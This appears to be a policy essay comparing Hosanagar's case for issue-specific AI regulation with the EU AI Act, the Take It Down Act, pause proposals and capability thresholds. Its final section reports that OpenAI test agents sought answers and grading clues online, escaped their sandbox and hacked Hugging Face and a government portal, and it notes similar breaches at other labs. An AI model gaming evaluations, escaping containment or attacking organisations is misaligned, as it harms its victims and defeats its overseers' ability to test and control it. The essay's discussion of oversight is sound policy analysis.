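Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act follows the structure of European product safety law and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs and scoring borrowers. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have no specific obligations. The Act mostly fits Hosanagar's advice, because it does not hold a spam filter to the same rules as a hiring tool and it requires countries to provide sandboxes.

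Its chapter on general-purpose models fits less well. Hosanagar advised against regulating language or image models in general, but the chapter sets duties according to what a model can do, whatever customers use it for. Still, those duties fall on the models' developers, so a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot has no duties under that chapter.

The EU changed the timetable in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's guide *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026.

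| Part of the Act | Date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

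The delay happened partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards.

As a result, the rules for hiring and lending, which are closest to what Hosanagar recommended, do not yet apply. The Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models, however. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

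The delay gives companies more time but saves them little work. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they keep what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also says the extension does not materially reduce the work required.

The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge. This duty concerns employees, so it was never a substitute for Hosanagar's lessons in schools.

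### The United States and the Take It Down Act

Werbach also made the panel's main remarks on American law. He said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not bind private companies but would influence them indirectly, because the government buys so much technology. He added that about 700 AI bills were pending in the states. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Four months later Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a good example of issue-specific regulation. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Prosecutors enforce the criminal ban, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement. That requirement did not take effect until 19 May 2026.

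The law has the advantage Hosanagar claimed for narrow rules, since a shop that generates pictures of furniture has no new obligations. But it doesn't cover the other harms he named, such as deepfakes used to start riots or empty bank accounts, unless the images are intimate. A short deadline also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful pictures without checking them properly, so even a narrow rule can affect harmless uses.

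The Take It Down Act puts no duty on the companies whose models produce the images. Mercatus Center's *The Deepfake Challenge* favours this kind of law, which punishes people who spread harmful content, because it is unclear whether developers can prevent such content. By contrast, Bao Kham Chau and George He argue in a paper summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) that developers should be liable in most cases because they can prevent misuse at the lowest cost.

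Who is right depends partly on how the model is released. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, but once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards. Hosanagar suggested on the panel that open-source technology could make it easier for competitors to enter the market and so prevent regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour. If more developers made their models open source, governments would have to rely more on rules for users and platforms.

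The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes is also issue-specific, but it applies to AI systems that generate the images. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A rule can therefore target one harm and still bind developers, and the write-up of Hosanagar's advice does not rule this out.

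### Gaps between narrow rules

The main objection to issue-specific regulation is that one model has many uses, and lawmakers will not think of all of them. The European Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026 over AI agents that hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A regulator with rules only for deepfakes and financial fraud would have had no basis for such an investigation. Ordinary hacking laws might not help much either, since they usually require a person who intended the break-in.

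The best reply is that uses of AI differ too much for one rule. An auditor tests a hiring tool by comparing selection rates between groups, and an image generator by checking whether it will make nude images of a real person. Neither test would help assess the other system. A rule that covered both would have to be as vague as "assess the risks", and a careless company could comply with paperwork alone.

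Narrow rules can also become outdated. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a new technology tend to be "bespoke but brittle" and to displace older legal principles that would have worked. Lawmakers can avoid some of this by defining the harm without specifying the technology. The Take It Down Act does so in part, because it covers both real and AI-generated photographs, and a victim does not have to prove which kind an image is.

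That solution works only for harms that lawmakers can already describe. A general duty on the largest developers to test their models and report incidents would help with the harms that narrow rules miss, and would place very little burden on the hundreds of harmless uses.

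## Where he differs from the light-touch and precautionary camps

Hosanagar shares the main worry of the light-touch camp, which is that rules will stifle innovation. That camp would rely on existing law, markets and voluntary standards until someone shows harm, whereas Hosanagar wants to check algorithms before release. This brings him closer to the precautionary camp, which would restrict or slow AI in advance because some harms may be severe or irreversible.

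### The two camps

In *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations* (2022), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and several co-authors make the light-touch case. They argue that the law already covers most of the harm algorithms do. Job applicants rejected by a biased tool can sue under anti-discrimination law, and many agencies can order the recall of a dangerous product. They say that requiring developers to prove their software harmless before release would treat it as "guilty until proven innocent", and would be slow because some companies update their software every day. They cite a European Commission estimate that a single requirement of the AI Act, as first proposed, would cost a company between $193,000 and $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. Google could easily pay that, but it might put a start-up with five employees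 out of business.

Chilson supports audits as long as companies choose to have them. Hosanagar would have accepted voluntary audits as a first step in 2019, but he wanted regulation as well.

The camp's best historical example comes from John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, in *Audits, ‘soft laws’ and ‘automation bias’* (Sundar, Schmit and Villasenor, 2023). In 1986 Congress gave emails more than 180 days old weaker privacy protection. Storage was limited, so people constantly deleted older messages to make room for new ones, and Congress treated any that remained after 180 days as less important. Most people's stored emails are now older than that, but the provision was still in force in 2023 because Congress could not agree on a replacement.

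Hosanagar and Villasenor both complain that lawmakers are slower than technology. Villasenor takes the delay as a reason to pass fewer laws about new technology, while Hosanagar took it in 2019 as a reason to create a safety board. An expert agency could have revised the email rule without waiting for Congress, if the law had given it that power.

The light-touch camp does not oppose all new law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees room for a modest federal statute, since anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto. The camp's main target has changed, though. Chilson attacked rules about bias in 2022, while R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a bill to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far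 more capable than people.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, makes the precautionary case. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what its makers intend, and that another year or two of research will not be enough to find out. He thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the United States would have to pause its own AI research to gain time and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

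His argument is strongest against the light-touch camp's reliance on lawsuits, because a court can compensate a rejected job applicant years later but cannot undo a catastrophe. Its weakness is that almost any restriction can look justified if the imagined harm is large enough, so much depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Many people now consider the risk serious. More than 50,000 signed a 2025 statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it.

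### Will companies govern themselves?

By 2024 Hosanagar did not expect Silicon Valley to put governance first. Just before this remark, Knowledge at Wharton's write-up calls strong regulation "an imperative", but that phrase is the writer's, not a quotation from him.

He did think competition could help, and gave the example of Perplexity, an AI search engine that focused on transparency and accuracy. "It's not because they want to do good," he said. "It's because that gives them a competitive advantage."

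The example works because Perplexity's users can check its answers. A user who gets the wrong opening time for a museum finds out on arrival and may try another search engine. But a hiring tool's customer is the employer, so the applicants it treats unfairly cannot switch to another tool. Competition therefore probably protects people least in the settings where Hosanagar most wanted audits.

Competition can also push companies the other way. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose, with invented scores, that two companies get 3 points each if both take time over safety and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A company always gains one point by rushing,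 so both rush and get 2 points each instead of 3.

A 2-point fine for rushing would change the result. A company that rushed alone would get 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by being careful. If its rival rushed too, it would get nothing instead of 1. On the panel, Werbach recommended a "regulatory backstop", a minimum standard for all companies, to prevent this kind of "race to the bottom". But the regulator would have to catch offenders more than half the time for the expected fine to exceed the point gained by rushing, and New York's hiring law shows how hard catching them can be.

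Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks market forces can reward care too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He writes that almost every time a few recruits have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He has an obvious interest in the theory, and his evidence for it is mostly his own experience. He now proposes legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, so even he doesn't think setting an example is enough.

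Regulation carries its own risk of regulatory capture. A large developer might welcome an expensive licence that its smaller rivals could not afford. Hosanagar suggests open-source technology as a protection, and it could help because a start-up that can download a good model avoids the high cost of training one. But it would help only if companies that build on downloaded models did not need the licence too.

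The panel write-up then gives the main drawback of his suggestion, which is that open models have too many users for a regulator to track. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) supports this by describing models that run on personal computers, where regulators can't see them, and without their original safeguards. It says these models are only a few months behind the most advanced systems. Open source may therefore weaken both big companies' influence over the rules and the rules themselves.

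Promises that are easy to keep are poor evidence about self-governance, and cases in which a company had to choose between its commitments and its lead over a rival would be better evidence. Outside researchers could record what each developer promised and what it did in such cases, then compare these developers with companies legally required to do the same things. They would also need to know whether either group caused less harm. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, propose a standard, independently verified system for tracking harms from AI, which could supply that information. If the voluntary group did as well as the regulated one, the evidence would favor the hope Hosanagar expressed about self-governance in 2019 over the doubt he expressed in 2024.

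### Would slowing development help?

The most famous call for a slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose one if the labs would not. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

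The pause proposed in the letter would not have stopped all AI research. Labs and independent experts would use it to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee those protocols. They were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Hosanagar had also called for outside audits, but of finished algorithms before companies used them for something like lending, whereas the letter called for outside involvement while developers were still building the model.

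Hosanagar rejected a six-month pause that May but called the concerns behind it "legitimate", including the use of AI in warfare, "AI going out of control" and the loss of jobs, according to Knowledge at Wharton. He thought a pause was infeasible and said that even if it were feasible, it would change nothing, because the education and retraining people needed would take about ten years.

He was right that the labs would not stop. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written a year later for the institute that organised the letter, still described the race to build more powerful systems as "out-of-control and unregulated".

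His second argument is weaker, because the letter called for a pause to do safety work, not to retrain Congress. Six months is too short to change a school curriculum, but it may be long enough to agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft. The ten-year estimate also supports a longer pause at least as well as it supports no pause. If people need a decade to adapt and the technology is advancing faster than that, one solution is to slow the technology, which is close to Lifland's demand for many years of slowdown. However, a ten-year pause would be much harder to arrange than a six-month one.

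A smaller experiment began in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its security against theft. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

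Lifland reports a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, so the model they start in January may be stronger than the one they would have started in November.

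He expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to that throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later, respectively. Lifland stresses that these estimated delays, which come from a model of future events, are very uncertain.

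The delay gives Hosanagar's position mixed support. It shows that a company can stop a major training run without a law or an agreement with its rivals, so a short pause is sometimes feasible. The estimate of two to three days seems to support his view that a brief pause changes little. But the length of the delay is the wrong measure of a pause meant to improve security, because security can improve even if the schedule barely changes.

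The delay should be judged by whether Anthropic can show improvements in January that it would not have made anyway. Before and after the delay, outside evaluators could try to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and test its alignment. A similar company that kept training would give a rough comparison. If six weeks of work made theft much harder, Hosanagar would have been wrong to say that nothing can change in six months. If the results were the same, the case for short pauses would be weak, though Lifland's case for a long one would still hold.

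### Should rules cover models before anyone uses them?

Hosanagar preferred rules on particular uses of AI to rules on language models in general. On the same panel, Werbach agreed that arbitrary thresholds are usually a bad idea, but said regulators need some threshold for catastrophic risks, even a "highly imperfect" one. He thought there was a remote possibility that AI would become superintelligent and threaten humanity, but he took seriously the chance of "mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure".

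A threshold might be an amount of computing power used in training, or a score on a test of hacking skill. Any developer whose model exceeded it would have extra duties, whatever customers later did with the model. The threshold is arbitrary because a model just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above. Computing power is also a poor guide once developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it, so regulators would have to keep changing the threshold.

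The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objects to the whole approach in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, comparing it with locking people up for what they are able to do. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because societies do restrict some people before they do anything wrong, for example by requiring a licence to handle explosives. The threat of prison also deters most people who could commit a crime, and nobody knows how to deter a model in the same way.

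The dispute became less theoretical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing unreleased models on cybersecurity problems inside a sealed-off computer environment. According to MacCarthy and Beier, the models looked for the answers online and for clues about how OpenAI was grading them, instead of solving the problems. They got out of the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, puts the number of agents involved at 700 and adds that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into an Australian government health portal.

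Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Many of these may turn out to be minor, so the figure should not be read as a count of successful attacks.

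A rule on how people use AI would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models and no customer was using them. An audit just before release would also have come too late. The attack strongly supports Werbach's view that some duties must begin earlier.

They don't show that lawmakers need to regulate everything about a model. Lawmakers could address one harm, the escape of AI agents from tests, by requiring developers to isolate the models they test, monitor them and report any breakout. This would be an issue-specific rule of the kind Hosanagar recommends, except that it would apply during development. David Hoffman, a Duke University professor, argues for this kind of outside oversight in an article summarised in *AI Governance* (Cahoon and Sparacino, 2026). He sees the Hugging Face attack as a failure of governance, not a case of "rogue AI".

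Such a rule would still need a threshold, because a student who tests a small model on a laptop poses little danger. Lawmakers would have to say which tests are risky enough to count. The rule might also not be enough. MacCarthy and Beier think better controls might have contained OpenAI's models, but they warn that a powerful enough model might escape the best sandbox anyone can now build.

Investigators could test that by repeating the same evaluations under strict isolation, with constant monitoring and no internet access. If the agents stayed inside, a narrow rule on testing would probably deal with this danger. If they still got out, the case for Werbach's threshold, and perhaps for refusing to train some models, would be much stronger. Regulators would also need a full record of incidents, including whether each one happened in testing or in use and how capable the model was. They cannot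 yet count on getting one even in Europe, where LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty to report has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported.
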